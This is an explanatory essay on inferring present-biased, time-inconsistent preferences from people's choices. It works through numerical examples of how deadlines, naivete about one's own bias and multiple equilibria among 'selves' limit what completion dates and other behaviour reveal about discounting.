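# Inferring time-inconsistent preferences from choices: how deadlines and multiple equilibria limit what behaviour reveals

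## Time-inconsistent preferences and what it means to infer them

A person has time-inconsistent preferences if the plan they judge best today will no longer seem best to them later, even though they have learned nothing new. For example, a student decides on Monday to write an essay on Thursday, but on Thursday would rather write it on Friday. Economists use such preferences to explain why people put off unpleasant tasks, save less than they intended and pay for arrangements that restrict their own later choices. Such behaviour can usually be explained in a more ordinary way too. The student may have delayed the essay because Thursday was busier than expected, without any change in preferences.

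Inferring time-inconsistent preferences from choices means working back from what people did to how they weigh the present against the future. Economists attempt this with records of tax filing, fines and saving, and computer scientists face the same problem when they write algorithms that learn people's goals from their behaviour. The inference is hard because behaviour also depends on how people expect to act later, how burdensome a task is on a given day, and when the deadline falls.

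### Discount functions

A *discount function* gives the weight a person places now on a benefit or cost that arrives after a given delay. D(t) is the weight at a delay of t days, with D(0) = 1. To compare two plans, the person multiplies every benefit and cost by its weight, adds up the results for each plan, and prefers the plan with the larger total.

Under *exponential discounting*, D(t) = δᵗ for some δ between 0 and 1, so each extra day of delay shrinks the weight by the same factor. Paul Samuelson proposed this form in 1937, and it became standard in economics, mostly because it is easy to work with. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes Samuelson on the "arbitrariness" of the assumptions behind exponential discounting.

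*Hyperbolic discounting* weights a reward t days away by D(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means steeper discounting. With k = 1, delaying a reward from today until tomorrow halves its weight, whereas delaying it from day 99 until day 100 reduces its weight by only about one per cent.

*Present-biased* or β-δ discounting keeps the exponential pattern but multiplies every weight after the present by an extra factor, β, which is less than 1. The weights are 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak devised this form in 1968 to describe how one generation cares about the next, and David Laibson applied it to a single person in the 1990s. In *Instantaneous Gratification*, Harris and Laibson express the bias as the gap between a short-run discount rate, −ln βδ, and a long-run rate, −ln δ. With β = 0.7 and a daily δ of 0.99, the discount rate is about 37 per cent a day from today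 to tomorrow and 1 per cent a day after that.

The parameters in this table make all three forms agree about tomorrow and disagree about everything later.

| Delay in days | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| β-δ, with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Miller and Yampolskiy apply the hyperbolic weights to a small example. On Monday a person learns that Tuesday will bring a choice between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday. The numbers are best read as units of enjoyment, because someone who can borrow and lend will value dated payments at the market interest rate, whatever their taste for waiting. On Monday the 16 is worth 16/2 = 8 and the 30 is worth 30/3 = 10, so the person hopes to wait. On Tuesday the 16 is available immediately and worth 16, while the 30 is still a day away and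 worth 30/2 = 15, so the person takes the 16, even though nothing has changed since Monday except that a day has passed.

The β-δ weights in the table give the same reversal, valuing the two options at 8 and 15 on Monday and at 16 and 15 on Tuesday. An exponential discounter with δ = 0.5 prefers the 16 on both days, valuing the options at 8 and 7.5 on Monday and at 16 and 15 on Tuesday. That person is extremely impatient but consistent, so impatience alone is not evidence of present bias. Evidence of present bias would have to show the trade-off shifting as the dates come closer.

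The same bias leads people to delay costs. In *Doing It Now or Later*, which defines "present-biased preferences" in these terms, O'Donoghue and Rabin describe a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. They expect that in February virtually everyone would choose the seven hours, but that on April 1 most people would put the work off.

### Why only exponential discounting is consistent

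Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked which discount functions never produce a reversal of this kind. He noted that the weight a person gives a future pleasure can depend on its calendar date and on how far away it is. Champagne on September 26 may matter a lot to a person because that day is their birthday, or matter little because the day is months away. Only the distance changes as the day approaches. A discount function that depends only on distance is *stationary*, and Strotz proved that exponential discounting is the only stationary form under which a person who keeps reconsidering a plan will keep confirming it.

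The proof is short when time is measured in whole days. Suppose a person is choosing between a reward on day s and another on day s + 1. Seen from day 0, a unit of the later reward is worth D(s + 1)/D(s) units of the earlier one. On day s, it is worth D(1)/D(0), which equals D(1). If these two ratios differ, the person's ranking will reverse between day 0 and day s for any pair in which the size of the earlier reward divided by the size of the later one lies between them. Under the weights 1/(1 + t), the ratio is 0.67 on Monday and 0.5 on Tuesday, and 16/30, or 0.53, lies between the two. To rule out reversals for every pair and every date, D(s + 1)/D(s) must equal D(1) for all s. Each day then shrinks the weight by the same factor, so D(t) = D(1)ᵗ, which is exponential discounting with δ = D(1).

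Time-consistent discounting has to be exponential only if the discount function is stationary. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, let the function change as the decision maker ages and found that plans stay consistent exactly when the weights used at each later date are the original weights times some constant. Someone who gives full weight to every day up to a fixed date, and none to any day after it, passes this test without discounting exponentially, while an agent who always counts only today and tomorrow fails it and can do very badly as a result. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, such an agent can collect a single reward that grows with each day of waiting, from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. Waiting one more day always looks worthwhile, so the agent waits for ever and collects nothing.

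### The game between selves

On any one day the person in the example has orderly preferences and acts on them, and so meets the usual economic definition of rationality, as Miller and Yampolskiy stress. But the person's preferences on different days conflict, so economists treat the person in each period as a separate decision maker, called a *self*. Monday's self cares what happens on Tuesday but cannot make Tuesday's choices.

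Strotz, who wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals", saw two sensible responses to time-inconsistent preferences. A person can precommit by removing a later option or attaching a penalty to it. Strotz himself took his annual salary in twelve monthly payments rather than nine, although nine would have let him earn interest. Where commitment is impossible, a person can use *consistent planning*, discarding every plan that some later self would abandon and choosing the best of the rest.

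His mathematics for this second strategy was wrong. He let each self rearrange consumption only within a vanishingly short interval whose total was fixed, so no self decided how much to leave for the others. He concluded that a consistent planner would act like an exponential discounter whose constant rate equals the person's true rate at the present moment. If that were right, nobody could detect a consistent planner's inconsistent preferences from an unconstrained consumption path. Pollak showed the error in 1968, and *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner* (Tyson, 2007) traces the long debate about strategic equilibrium that followed. Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari took the decisive step in 1973 by treating each decision date as a distinct player and looking for the Nash equilibria of the resulting game, the combinations of strategies from which no player gains by departing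 alone.

He and Zhou (2021), in *Who Are I*, give the modern definition for a problem with separate periods. A plan is an *equilibrium* if, at every date and in every situation that could arise, the planned action is the best one for the current self, given that all later selves will follow the plan. When there is a last date, one can find such a plan by reasoning backwards from it, which is how a deadline affects choices made long before it. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium exists under fairly general conditions even without a last date, but it need not be unique. Bernheim and Ray (1986), in *On the Existence of Markov-Consistent Plans Under Production Uncertainty*, note that there is often no simple equilibrium, meaning one in which the past affects current decisions only through the current state, such as the person's wealth.

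All this assumes that Monday's self knows what Tuesday's self will want. In *Choice and Procrastination*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000) relax this assumption by adding a parameter, β̂, the present bias a person expects to have in future. A *sophisticated* person has β̂ = β and predicts their bias correctly. A *naive* person has β̂ = 1 and expects later selves to behave as today's self would like. A *partially naive* person has β̂ between β and 1, so they expect to be present-biased but underestimate how strongly.

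Beliefs can change behaviour even when the discount function stays the same. Suppose the example also lets the person take 9 on Monday and give up Tuesday's choice. Let β = 0.5 and δ = 1, so that Tuesday's self would take the 16 if given the choice. A sophisticated person foresees this, values the 16 at 8 on Monday, and takes the 9. A naive person expects to wait for the 30, values it at 15 on Monday, and turns down the 9, but then takes the 16 on Tuesday. A partially naive person, who expects Tuesday's β to be β̂, expects to wait only if 30β̂ exceeds 16. On Monday, this person therefore acts like the naive person if β̂ is above about 0.53 and like the sophisticated person if it is below.

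So a small error about oneself may have no effect or a large one, depending on the situation. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove a similar result for tasks that people put off. In any given setting, severe procrastination does not occur below some minimum degree of naivete, but even the slightest naivete leads to severe procrastination in some setting.

Everyday evidence on how much people know about their own future bias is mixed. Only someone who expects self-control problems would want fewer options tomorrow, so the demand for alcohol clinics and Christmas clubs (savings schemes that hold the money until the holidays) suggests sophistication. Smokers who keep predicting that they will have the willpower to quit tomorrow suggest naivety. O'Donoghue and Rabin think most people have some of both. Applied economists nevertheless tended to assume full sophistication, and Tyson complains that this became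 standard practice mainly because people described it that way. The assumption matters a good deal for estimating β, because the same β leads to different behaviour depending on what people believe about their future bias.

### The observer's problem

An observer has to run this reasoning in reverse. In the forward direction it is a mapping:

*(discount function, beliefs about later selves, payoffs, deadline, equilibrium) → behaviour*

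The observer sees the behaviour and may also know the deadline, but cannot see the rest of the left-hand side, which includes the discount function they want to infer.

Econometricians call a preference parameter *identified* by a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine a single value for it. Otherwise, all the values that fit the data equally well form an *identified set*. Both concepts concern what an observer could learn from knowing the exact frequency of every choice, so neither depends on sample size.

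Suppose the observer knows all the amounts in the example and sees someone take the 9 on Monday. An exponential discounter takes it if δ is below 0.55. A sophisticated person with δ = 1 takes it if β is below 0.53, and a naive person with δ = 1 takes it if β is below 0.3. The identified set includes all of these people, so it contains some with no present bias and some with a great deal of it. Watching the same person face the same choice repeatedly would not shrink the set.

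Now suppose the person turns down the 9 and takes the 16 on Tuesday. No exponential discounter would do this. Preferring 16 now to 30 a day later requires δ below 0.53, and then on Monday the 9 is worth more than either later reward. A sophisticated β-δ discounter who would take the 16 on Tuesday would also have taken the 9 on Monday. Within these families, only someone who mispredicted on Monday what they would do on Tuesday could make both choices, so the two choices are enough to reveal both present bias and naivete.

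That inference depends on the observer knowing the payoffs. Suppose taking the 9 involves paperwork that reduces its value to the person by 1, and the observer doesn't know this. An exponential discounter with δ = 0.52 then compares 8 on Monday with 16 × 0.52 = 8.32 from Tuesday's option, and waits. On Tuesday this person prefers the 16 to 30 × 0.52 = 15.6, and takes it. These are the same choices the naive person made, so a small unobserved change in one payoff is enough to put consistent preferences back into the identified set.

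Nobody observes people's beliefs about their own later choices. In *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) object that assumptions about these beliefs are hard to test directly. They propose observing how people choose between sets of options instead, because someone who would rather not have an option available tomorrow evidently expects to pick it. But they also show that a model in which preferences never change, but resisting temptation lowers utility, can reproduce any finite set of choices that Strotz's model allows, so even choices between sets of options can be explained in another way.

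*Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) sets out the observer's problem for tasks with a deadline. A person with parameters δ, β and β̂ has T periods in which to do a task once. Each period brings a new net payoff from doing the task, which the person sees before deciding whether to act or wait. There may be a penalty for never doing it. The person knows the probabilities of the different payoffs, called the *payoff distribution*, but the observer does not. The observer sees the *completion rate* in each period, which is the probability that the person does the task then, given that they have not done it before.

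Heidhues and Strack deliberately make inference easy by assuming that the observer knows every completion rate exactly and knows that the payoff distribution is the same in every period. Without the second assumption, the observer could infer nothing about time preferences from the completion rates. Suppose the payoff from doing the task on a given day is either 0 or −1, and the chance of a 0 may vary over time. The observer can then set each day's chance of a 0 equal to that day's completion rate and reproduce any record, for any β and any degree of self-knowledge.

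## How a deadline sets the day on which a task is done

In Heidhues and Strack's model, the observer cannot see the cost of doing the task on any given day. Even an observer who can see it may infer the wrong preferences, because when a person acts also depends on the deadline, sometimes in ways that look arbitrary. The deadline's effect is easiest to follow when the cost is the same every day.

### Reasoning back from the deadline

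A person must do a task once, on any day from day 1 to the deadline, day T. The task takes 10 units of effort on the day it is done. Each day of delay adds 1 to a charge that the person pays after the deadline. The penalty for missing the deadline is large enough that nobody would choose to miss it. The person has δ = 1 and β = 0.75, and a self who is indifferent between acting and waiting will wait, as Heidhues and Strack also assume. The example simplifies O'Donoghue and Rabin's model in *Choice and Procrastination*, where a finished task brings a benefit every day afterwards, so each day of delay forfeits one day's benefit.

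Acting today costs 10. Judged today, leaving the task for k days costs 0.75(10 + k), since the effort and the extra charges then all lie in the future. That is 8.25 for a delay of one day, 9 for two, 9.75 for three and 10.5 for four. Today, the person would rather leave the task for up to three days than do it now, but would rather do it now than leave it for four. O'Donoghue and Rabin call this three-day limit the person's *maximum tolerable delay*.

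A sophisticated person works out what each later self will do, starting with the last. The self on day T has to act. The selves on days T − 1, T − 2 and T − 3 wait, because leaving the task to day T delays it by at most three days. The self on day T − 4 acts, because waiting would delay the task by four days. The three selves before that likewise wait for day T − 4, and the self on day T − 8 acts. The person would therefore act on days T, T − 4, T − 8 and so on if the task were still undone, and does it on the earliest of these days.

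A time-consistent person with δ = 1 does the task on day 1, because delay only adds charges. A naive person with β = 0.75 expects to be time-consistent from tomorrow, and so to do the task then if they wait today. Each day they compare 10 for doing it now with 8.25 for doing it tomorrow, so they wait until the deadline, day T, when they can no longer put it off.

| Deadline | Time-consistent | Sophisticated, β = 0.75 | Naive, β = 0.75 |
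|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Day 1 | Day 4 | Day 20 |
| Day 21 | Day 1 | Day 1 | Day 21 |
| Day 22 | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 22 |
| Day 23 | Day 1 | Day 3 | Day 23 |

With a deadline on day 21, the sophisticated person behaves exactly like someone with no present bias, as they would with any deadline a multiple of four days after day 1. If the deadline is day 4 or earlier, they wait until the last day, just as the naive person does, but with a deadline on day 5 they act at once. O'Donoghue and Rabin note that even with about a thousand periods to go, adding one more can change the period in which a sophisticated person acts. With no deadline, there would be no last day to reason from, and several patterns of behaviour would be possible.

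The idle period just before the deadline also appears when time is continuous rather than counted in whole days. Hyndman and Bisin (2021), in *Procrastination, Self-Imposed Deadlines and Other Commitment Devices*, study a continuous-time model in which the cost of the task fluctuates and the present self is in control for only an instant. An instant before the deadline, a sophisticated person does the task only if it costs nothing, since the next self is about to do it anyway. The naive person in their model waits until the deadline unless the cost falls to zero first.

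The size of the penalty matters as well as its date. Suppose the penalty for missing the deadline is 13, on top of the delay charges, rather than some enormous amount. The self on day T would now let the deadline pass, because 0.75 × 13 = 9.75 is less than 10. The self on day T − 1 foresees this and acts, because the burden of waiting would be 0.75 × 14 = 10.5. Everything then happens a day earlier, as if the deadline were day T − 1. With a penalty of 12, everything happens two days earlier. The naive person, who expected to act on day T, misses the deadline. An observer therefore needs to know the penalty for missing the deadline, even if nobody in the data misses it.

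### Costs that change on a known schedule

With a constant cost, present bias can only delay the task, because a time-consistent person already acts on day 1. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin let costs and rewards vary from day to day in a way the person knows in advance. In one of their examples, someone has to miss one of the next four Saturday films to write a report. The films get better each week, so the cost of missing one rises from 3 to 5, 8 and then 13. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever it is written. A time-consistent person writes the report on the first Saturday. With β = 0.5, a naive person writes it on the last Saturday and misses the best film, while a sophisticated person writes it on the second. The sophisticated person waits on the first Saturday because they know they will write the report on the second, to avoid putting it off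 again on the third.

O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that for a task done once, a sophisticated person never acts later than a naive person with the same preferences. No such rule holds between sophisticated and time-consistent people. Suppose a person must write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday, and will miss a sports broadcast worth 3, 8 or 13 respectively. The paper brings a later reward of 12 if written on Friday and 18 if written on Saturday or Sunday. For a time-consistent person, the net payoffs are 9, 10 and 5, so they write on Saturday. A sophisticated person with β = 0.5 knows on Friday that their Saturday self would wait, because writing on Saturday would then be worth 0.5 × 18 − 8 = 1 and leaving it to Sunday would be worth 0.5 × (18 − 13) = 2.5. The choice on Friday is therefore between writing now, worth 0.5 × 12 − 3 = 3, and writing on Sunday, worth 2.5, so the sophisticated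 person writes on Friday, a day earlier than the time-consistent person.

This makes it hard to measure bias by delay. Heidhues and Strack report that earlier studies have treated completion close to a deadline as a sign of present bias. In these examples a naive person finishes at the deadline, but a sophisticated person with the same β may finish early, on time or ahead of everyone else, depending on the calendar.

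When the effort and reward for each day are known, some choices can also show that a person is time-inconsistent. O'Donoghue and Rabin give an example in which doing the task on day 1, 2 or 3 takes immediate effort of 0, 5 or 1 and brings a later reward of 1, 8 or 0, respectively. A naive person with β = 0.5 passes up day 1, worth 0.5, because they expect to act on day 2, which seems worth 0.5 × (8 − 5) = 1.5. On day 2 the effort is immediate, so acting is worth 0.5 × 8 − 5 = −1, while waiting until day 3 is worth 0.5 × (0 − 1) = −0.5. They therefore do the task on day 3 for no reward, even though day 1 offered a reward for no effort. No time-consistent person would do this, however they discount the future. The example involves no commitment device, which is what economists usually look for, but an observer has to know all six numbers to recognise the inconsistency.

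### Working back from the completion date

Suppose the cost is again constant at 10, and an observer sees the person do the task on day 3. The observer knows the costs, that δ = 1 and that the person is sophisticated, and wants to find β.

If the person tolerates a delay of c − 1 days but not c, the days on which they would act are c days apart. This cycle length c is what the completion date carries information about. Tolerating c − 1 days means that β(10 + c − 1) is at most 10, and refusing c days means that β(10 + c) is more than 10. So

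10/(10 + c) < β ≤ 10/(9 + c).

Suppose the observer also knows that the deadline is day 23. A whole number of cycles must fit into the 20 days between day 3 and day 23, so c divides 20. It cannot be 1 or 2, because the person would then have acted on day 1, so it must be 4, 5, 10 or 20.

| Cycle length | Days on which the person would act | Range of β |
|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 3, 7, 11, 15, 19, 23 | (0.714, 0.769] |
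| 5 days | 3, 8, 13, 18, 23 | (0.667, 0.714] |
| 10 days | 3, 13, 23 | (0.500, 0.526] |
| 20 days | 3, 23 | (0.333, 0.345] |

The first two ranges adjoin, so the identified set consists of three stretches with gaps between them. A person with β = 0.75 or β = 0.34 fits the observation, but a person with β = 0.6 does not, because their seven-day cycle would have led them to act on day 2. Because of these gaps, the average of values that fit could easily be a value that does not fit.

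Even these ranges depend on the task's cost. If it were 20 rather than 10, with the same daily charge, a four-day cycle would imply a β between 0.833 and 0.870.

An observer who does not know the deadline can infer much less. The selves on days 1 and 2 waited, so the cycle is at least three days long and β is at most 10/12, or 0.83. Every β up to that limit fits, since the deadline might have been day 3 itself. If the person might also be naive, the limit rises to 10/11, or 0.91, because a naive person puts the task off whenever a single day's delay is tolerable. Knowing the deadline roughly gives a result in between. If the observer knows only that it fell from day 20 to day 23, the cycle could be 3, 4, 5, 6, 9, 10, 17, 18, 19 or 20 days long, and the identified set is (0.333, 0.385], (0.500, 0.556] and (0.625, 0.833].

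Completion on day 1 is the least informative outcome. Whatever the person's cycle, a deadline exactly one cycle later would have led them to act on day 1, so an observer who does not know the deadline cannot rule out any value of β. Knowing that the deadline was day 21 rules out some values, but those remaining still include the range from 0.833 to 1, (0.667, 0.769], (0.500, 0.526] and (0.333, 0.345]. Prompt completion is therefore hardly evidence that a person has no present bias, even though such a person would be expected to act promptly.

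Experiments that observe the same person under two deadlines are more useful. In the first table, moving the deadline from day 23 to day 22 moves completion from day 3 to day 2, although day 3 is still available. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that removing a date on which a time-consistent person would not have acted never changes the date they choose, so the change reveals time inconsistency.

### People who misjudge their own bias

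A partially naive person predicts when later selves will act from β̂, the present bias they expect in future, rather than from their true present bias, β. Suppose β is again 0.75 and the deadline is day 23. If β̂ is no more than 10/13, or about 0.769, the person correctly expects later selves to tolerate a three-day delay, and acts on day 3 like a sophisticated person. If β̂ is any higher, they expect later selves to tolerate at most two days, and so always believe that one of them will act within the next three days. They find a three-day delay tolerable, so they keep waiting until day 23.

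So raising β̂ from 0.76 to 0.77 delays the task by 20 days, but raising it from 0.77 to 1 makes no difference. O'Donoghue and Rabin state more generally that a person keeps putting a task off if they believe their future tolerance for delay is at least one period shorter than their present tolerance. In their model, which has no deadline, such a person never does the task. Here the deadline limits the loss to 22 days' charges, compared with at most three days' charges for a sophisticated person.

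How this affects the inference depends on the day the task is completed. Among people who may underestimate their bias, the only ones who finish before the deadline are those who get the cycle length right and those whose bias is so slight that they act on day 1 regardless. Completion on day 3 therefore leaves the identified set for β unchanged and puts β̂ in the same range as β. Completion on day 23 shows that the person has some present bias, but very little about how much. A sophisticated person would wait that long only with a β of 0.31 or less, but a sufficiently naive person would do so with any β up to 0.91.

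People may also overestimate their bias, which Heidhues and Strack's definitions allow. Someone with β = 0.75 and β̂ = 0.7 expects later selves to follow a five-day cycle. If the deadline is day 20, they expect that waiting would delay the task until day 5. They are unwilling to wait four days, so they do the task on day 1. Their choice looks time-consistent, whereas a sophisticated person with the same β would wait until day 4.

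### Deadlines the observer cannot see

These calculations all use the deadline the person believes they face, which may differ from the official one. Suppose the official deadline is day 23, but a sophisticated person with β = 0.75 misreads the letter and thinks it is day 20. They act on day 4. An observer who relies on the official date looks for a cycle that divides evenly into the 19 days from day 4 to day 23. Because 19 is prime, only a 19-day cycle works, and this implies that β lies between 0.345 and 0.357. The observer mistakes a moderate present bias for an extreme one and could not detect the error from the data.

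People also set deadlines for themselves. Suppose that on the day before the task opens, when all the effort is still in the future, the same person can commit to an earlier deadline. They want to do the task on day 1, and can make sure they do by moving the deadline from day 23 to day 21. An observer who knows only about the day-23 deadline sees the task done on day 1 and infers that β is either above 0.833 or at most 0.5, which excludes the true value of 0.75.

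People often set themselves deadlines when they can. Bisin and Hyndman (2019), in *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, paid New York University students to alphabetize long lists of words. Among students with one list to finish within a week, 31.4 per cent chose a binding earlier deadline. Among those with three lists and two weeks, between 33 and 62 per cent did so for the first list, depending on the session. The experimenters recorded these choices, but someone who saw only the completion times and the official deadline would have assumed the wrong deadline for a large minority of the students.

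Hyndman and Bisin show that in theory an exponential discounter always prefers a later deadline, because it leaves more chances to do the task on a day when it is easy. A naive person believes the same reasoning applies to them. In the simulations, sophisticated people often want a deadline, usually the tightest one possible. Across nearly 12,000 combinations of parameters, about 43 per cent led to a deadline in the first twentieth of the available time, and fewer than 1 per cent led to one in the long middle stretch. By contrast, the students who set themselves a deadline for the single list chose one only 1.6 days before the official deadline on average, and many chose one less than 12 hours before it.

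A loose deadline could be a mistake by someone who is partly naive. Let β = 0.75 and β̂ = 0.8, so that the person expects later selves to follow a three-day cycle. They expect to do the task on day 2 if they keep the official deadline of day 23, and on day 1 if they move the deadline to day 22. They commit to day 22 and then put the task off until day 22. Razumovskii (2023) finds a similar problem in *Interim Deadline for Procrastinators*, where a person spreads effort over many periods and can set an intermediate target. Naive people set no target, sophisticated people set the best one, and partly sophisticated people set a wrong one that can leave them worse off than having no target. In the worked example, the observer has a clue that something is wrong, because no combination of β and β̂ leads to completion on day 22 when the deadline is day 23.

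Some deadlines may be only private resolutions. Bisin and Hyndman used survey answers to identify students who resembled those who had set deadlines, and classed them as present-biased. These students finished later than the others when there was one list, but not when there were three. Bisin and Hyndman attribute the difference to internal self-control, which may include "mental deadlines", though they did not observe any. In the worked example, a resolution would have no effect because a later self could ignore it without penalty. If such resolutions do work, they affect completion dates, but the model leaves them out and an observer would have no record of them.

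Sometimes the person doesn't know the deadline either. Someone putting off a change of diet, for example, can only guess the date after which the damage is done. *An anticipated surprise-hazard framework for risky intertemporal choices* (2025) considers the extreme case in which the chance of the deadline arriving in the next week, if it has not come already, is always the same. The expected time left then never gets shorter, so a person who once thinks it better to wait will keep thinking so unless something else about them changes. An observer who watched such a person for three weeks could not tell them from a naive person whose deadline was on day 23.

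## Why the same preferences allow several patterns of behaviour

Someone with no deadline for a task, such as making a will, has no last day to reason back from. The same is true of someone who thinks a deadline could arrive in any week. In these cases, a sophisticated person's preferences and costs may not determine what they do, because several plans can each be an equilibrium.

### The task without a deadline

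The task that takes 10 units of effort now has no deadline. Each day of delay adds a penalty of 1 unit, which falls on the next day, so never doing the task would be worse than any other plan. The person is sophisticated, with δ = 1 and β = 0.75. As before, the person weighs a delay of k days today as 0.75(10 + k), compared with 10 for doing the task immediately. They would therefore accept a delay of three days (9.75) but not four (10.5).

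Suppose every self expects the person to act on day 3 or, failing that, on day 7, day 11 and so on. For the self on day 3, acting costs 10 and waiting until day 7 costs 0.75 × 14 = 10.5, so that self acts. For the selves on days 1 and 2, waiting until day 3 costs 9 and 8.25, less than the 10 for acting at once, so they wait. If day 3 passed without action, the selves on days 4, 5 and 6 would wait for day 7. No self wants to depart from the plan, so it is an equilibrium.

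The same reasoning works for plans that start on day 1, 2 or 4. The table gives the cost of each plan to each self, assuming the task is still undone when that self's day comes. A self due to act bears a cost of 10, which waiting would raise to 10.5. Every other self waits, and bears less than the 10 it would bear by acting.

| Plan | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on days 1, 5, 9, … | 10 | 9.75 | 9 | 8.25 |
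| Act on days 2, 6, 10, … | 8.25 | 10 | 9.75 | 9 |
| Act on days 3, 7, 11, … | 9 | 8.25 | 10 | 9.75 |
| Act on days 4, 8, 12, … | 9.75 | 9 | 8.25 | 10 |
| Each self acts with probability 0.3 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

These four cycles are the only equilibria in which every self either certainly acts or certainly waits. If two consecutive acting days were less than four days apart, the self on the earlier day would rather wait for the later one to act. If they were more than four days apart, the self on the day after the first would act rather than wait that long.

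The last row of the table is an equilibrium in which selves choose at random, which drops the earlier convention that an indifferent self always waits. If each later self acts with probability p, a self who waits can expect a delay of 1/p days, at a cost of 0.75(10 + 1/p). A self will randomise only if this equals the 10 that acting costs, so 1/p = 10/3 and p = 0.3. There are other random equilibria, although O'Donoghue and Rabin, who describe both the cycles and this equilibrium, conjecture that it is the only random one. For example, the person could act with probability 0.6 on every second day and never on the days between. A self who is due to randomise can then expect waiting to bring a delay of 2/0.6 days, which is again 10/3. The selves in between wait because they expect a shorter delay.

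Several patterns are possible only when present bias is strong enough. If β is above 10/11 (about 0.91), waiting even one day is worse than acting now, so the only equilibrium is to act on day 1. Below that value, a sophisticated person always does the task eventually, as O'Donoghue and Rabin prove for the cycles, but the preferences do not determine when.

The choice of equilibrium matters even more for people who slightly underestimate their bias. Suppose β is 0.75 but the person expects later selves to have a β of 0.76. If they expect those selves to follow a cycle, they correctly predict a four-day one and finish by day 4. If they expect them to randomise, they believe that later selves will be indifferent between acting and waiting. But today's self has a slightly lower β, so waiting costs 10 × 0.75/0.76 = 9.87, compared with 10 for acting now, and the person waits every day for ever.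 The same happens whenever the expected β is above the true one. O'Donoghue and Rabin doubt that people hold such beliefs, and point out that any deadline, however distant, would rule them out.

### What a deadline does to the cycles

The cycles exist even without a deadline, and a deadline selects one of them. Each of the four deadlines considered earlier, from day 20 to day 23, selects a different cycle. A deadline also removes the random equilibria, because the self on the last day has to act, which gives each earlier self a definite best choice.

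So an observer who doesn't know the deadline faces much the same problem as one who doesn't know which cycle the person follows. Both know how long a delay a person with a given β would tolerate, but not where in the cycle day 1 falls. They could measure the cycle length only from the gap between two acting days, and they never see the second because the person completes the task on the first.

A private resolution can also change when a person finishes a task if there is no deadline, but not if there is one. A resolution to act on day 2, such as a note in a diary, changes no cost or preference. But if it leads every self to expect action on day 2 or, failing that, on day 6, the self on day 2 will act.

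### Rules that depend on past behaviour

In a one-off task, a self has a decision to make only if every earlier self has waited, so each day has only one relevant history. When the same temptation recurs, later selves can respond to what earlier ones did, which allows a further kind of equilibrium.

Suppose a cigarette gives 6 units of pleasure on the day it is smoked and 10 units of harm the next day. Let β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9. Today's self values today's cigarette at 6 − 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 1.5, and so is tempted. But it values tomorrow's cigarette at 0.5 × 0.9 × (6 − 0.9 × 10) = −1.35, and so hopes tomorrow's self will abstain.

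If later selves will smoke whatever happens today, today's self gains 1.5 by smoking, so smoking every day is an equilibrium. Suppose instead that the person follows a rule of never smoking and expects a single lapse to lead to smoking every day from then on. Abstaining is worth 0. Lapsing is worth 1.5 today, but today's self values all the later cigarettes at −13.5, so the total is −12 and the person abstains. Never smoking is also an equilibrium, because after a lapse each self would find it best to smoke, as expected.

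The psychologist George Ainslie has long explained self-control in this way. In *Intertemporal bargaining in habit* (2017), he says people learn to treat a present choice as a test case for their future choices. One cigarette does little damage, but a person who sees smoking it as evidence that they will keep smoking has much more to lose.

The threatened relapse does not have to last forever. If a lapse led to only one further day of smoking, the person would still lapse, because they would gain 1.5 − 1.35 = 0.15. Two further days would be enough to deter them. Douglas Bernheim, Debraj Ray and Şevin Yeltekin (2015) studied personal rules of this kind for saving. *Addiction and Bright-line Rules* (Dong, 2025) reports their finding that when people rely on the worst punishment their later selves would actually carry out, breaking the rule leads to a binge of at most two periods.

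In Dong's own model, relapse can be permanent. Past use of an addictive good harms the consumer and makes further use more attractive. In the equilibria Dong studies, a self's choice depends only on accumulated past use. A *bright-line rule* is a threshold in this accumulated use. Below the threshold the person keeps consumption low, and above it consumption climbs to a much higher level and stays there. Dong proves that a present-biased consumer without such a rule ends up consuming excessively, even if they start with little past use. With a rule, the same consumer can keep to moderate use, or in some cases use less than a time-consistent person would.

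An observer who ignores such rules can badly misjudge β. Suppose someone in the cigarette example never smokes. If later choices did not depend on today's, abstaining would require 6 − 9β ≤ 0, so β would have to be at least 0.67. If the person might be following a rule backed by the threat of permanent relapse, the condition becomes 6 − 36β ≤ 0, and any β from 0.17 upwards fits. The relapse never happens while the rule works, so the observer has no record of it.

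An observer could learn more from a lapse. Dong notes that in Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's 1988 model of time-consistent addiction, a person who finds abstinence best will not generally relapse after one small lapse. A full relapse after one cigarette therefore suggests time inconsistency. But the observer would have to rule out a common cause of the lapse and the relapse, such as a bereavement that made smoking more attractive both that day and for months afterwards.

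### When there is only one equilibrium

The threat of punishment by later selves can sustain strange behaviour even in someone with no present bias. In *Uniqueness in Infinitely Repeated Decision Problems*, Vieille and Weibull (2002) give an example in which a person chooses a consumption level x, greater than 0 and at most 1, in every period forever. Consumption today does not affect what is available tomorrow, and the person discounts exponentially. The utility of consuming x is log x, which reaches its maximum of 0 at x = 1, so the obvious plan is to choose x = 1 in every period.

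Yet there is also an equilibrium in which the first self chooses about 0.37, which gives a utility of −1, and every later self chooses 1. The first self accepts the loss for fear of what would follow otherwise:

- If the first self chooses 1 instead, the second self must choose a level worth −2.
- If the second self fails to do so, the third must choose a level worth −4.
- If the third self fails, the fourth must choose a level worth −8, and so on, doubling each time.

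As soon as some self carries out the required punishment, everyone afterwards returns to choosing 1.

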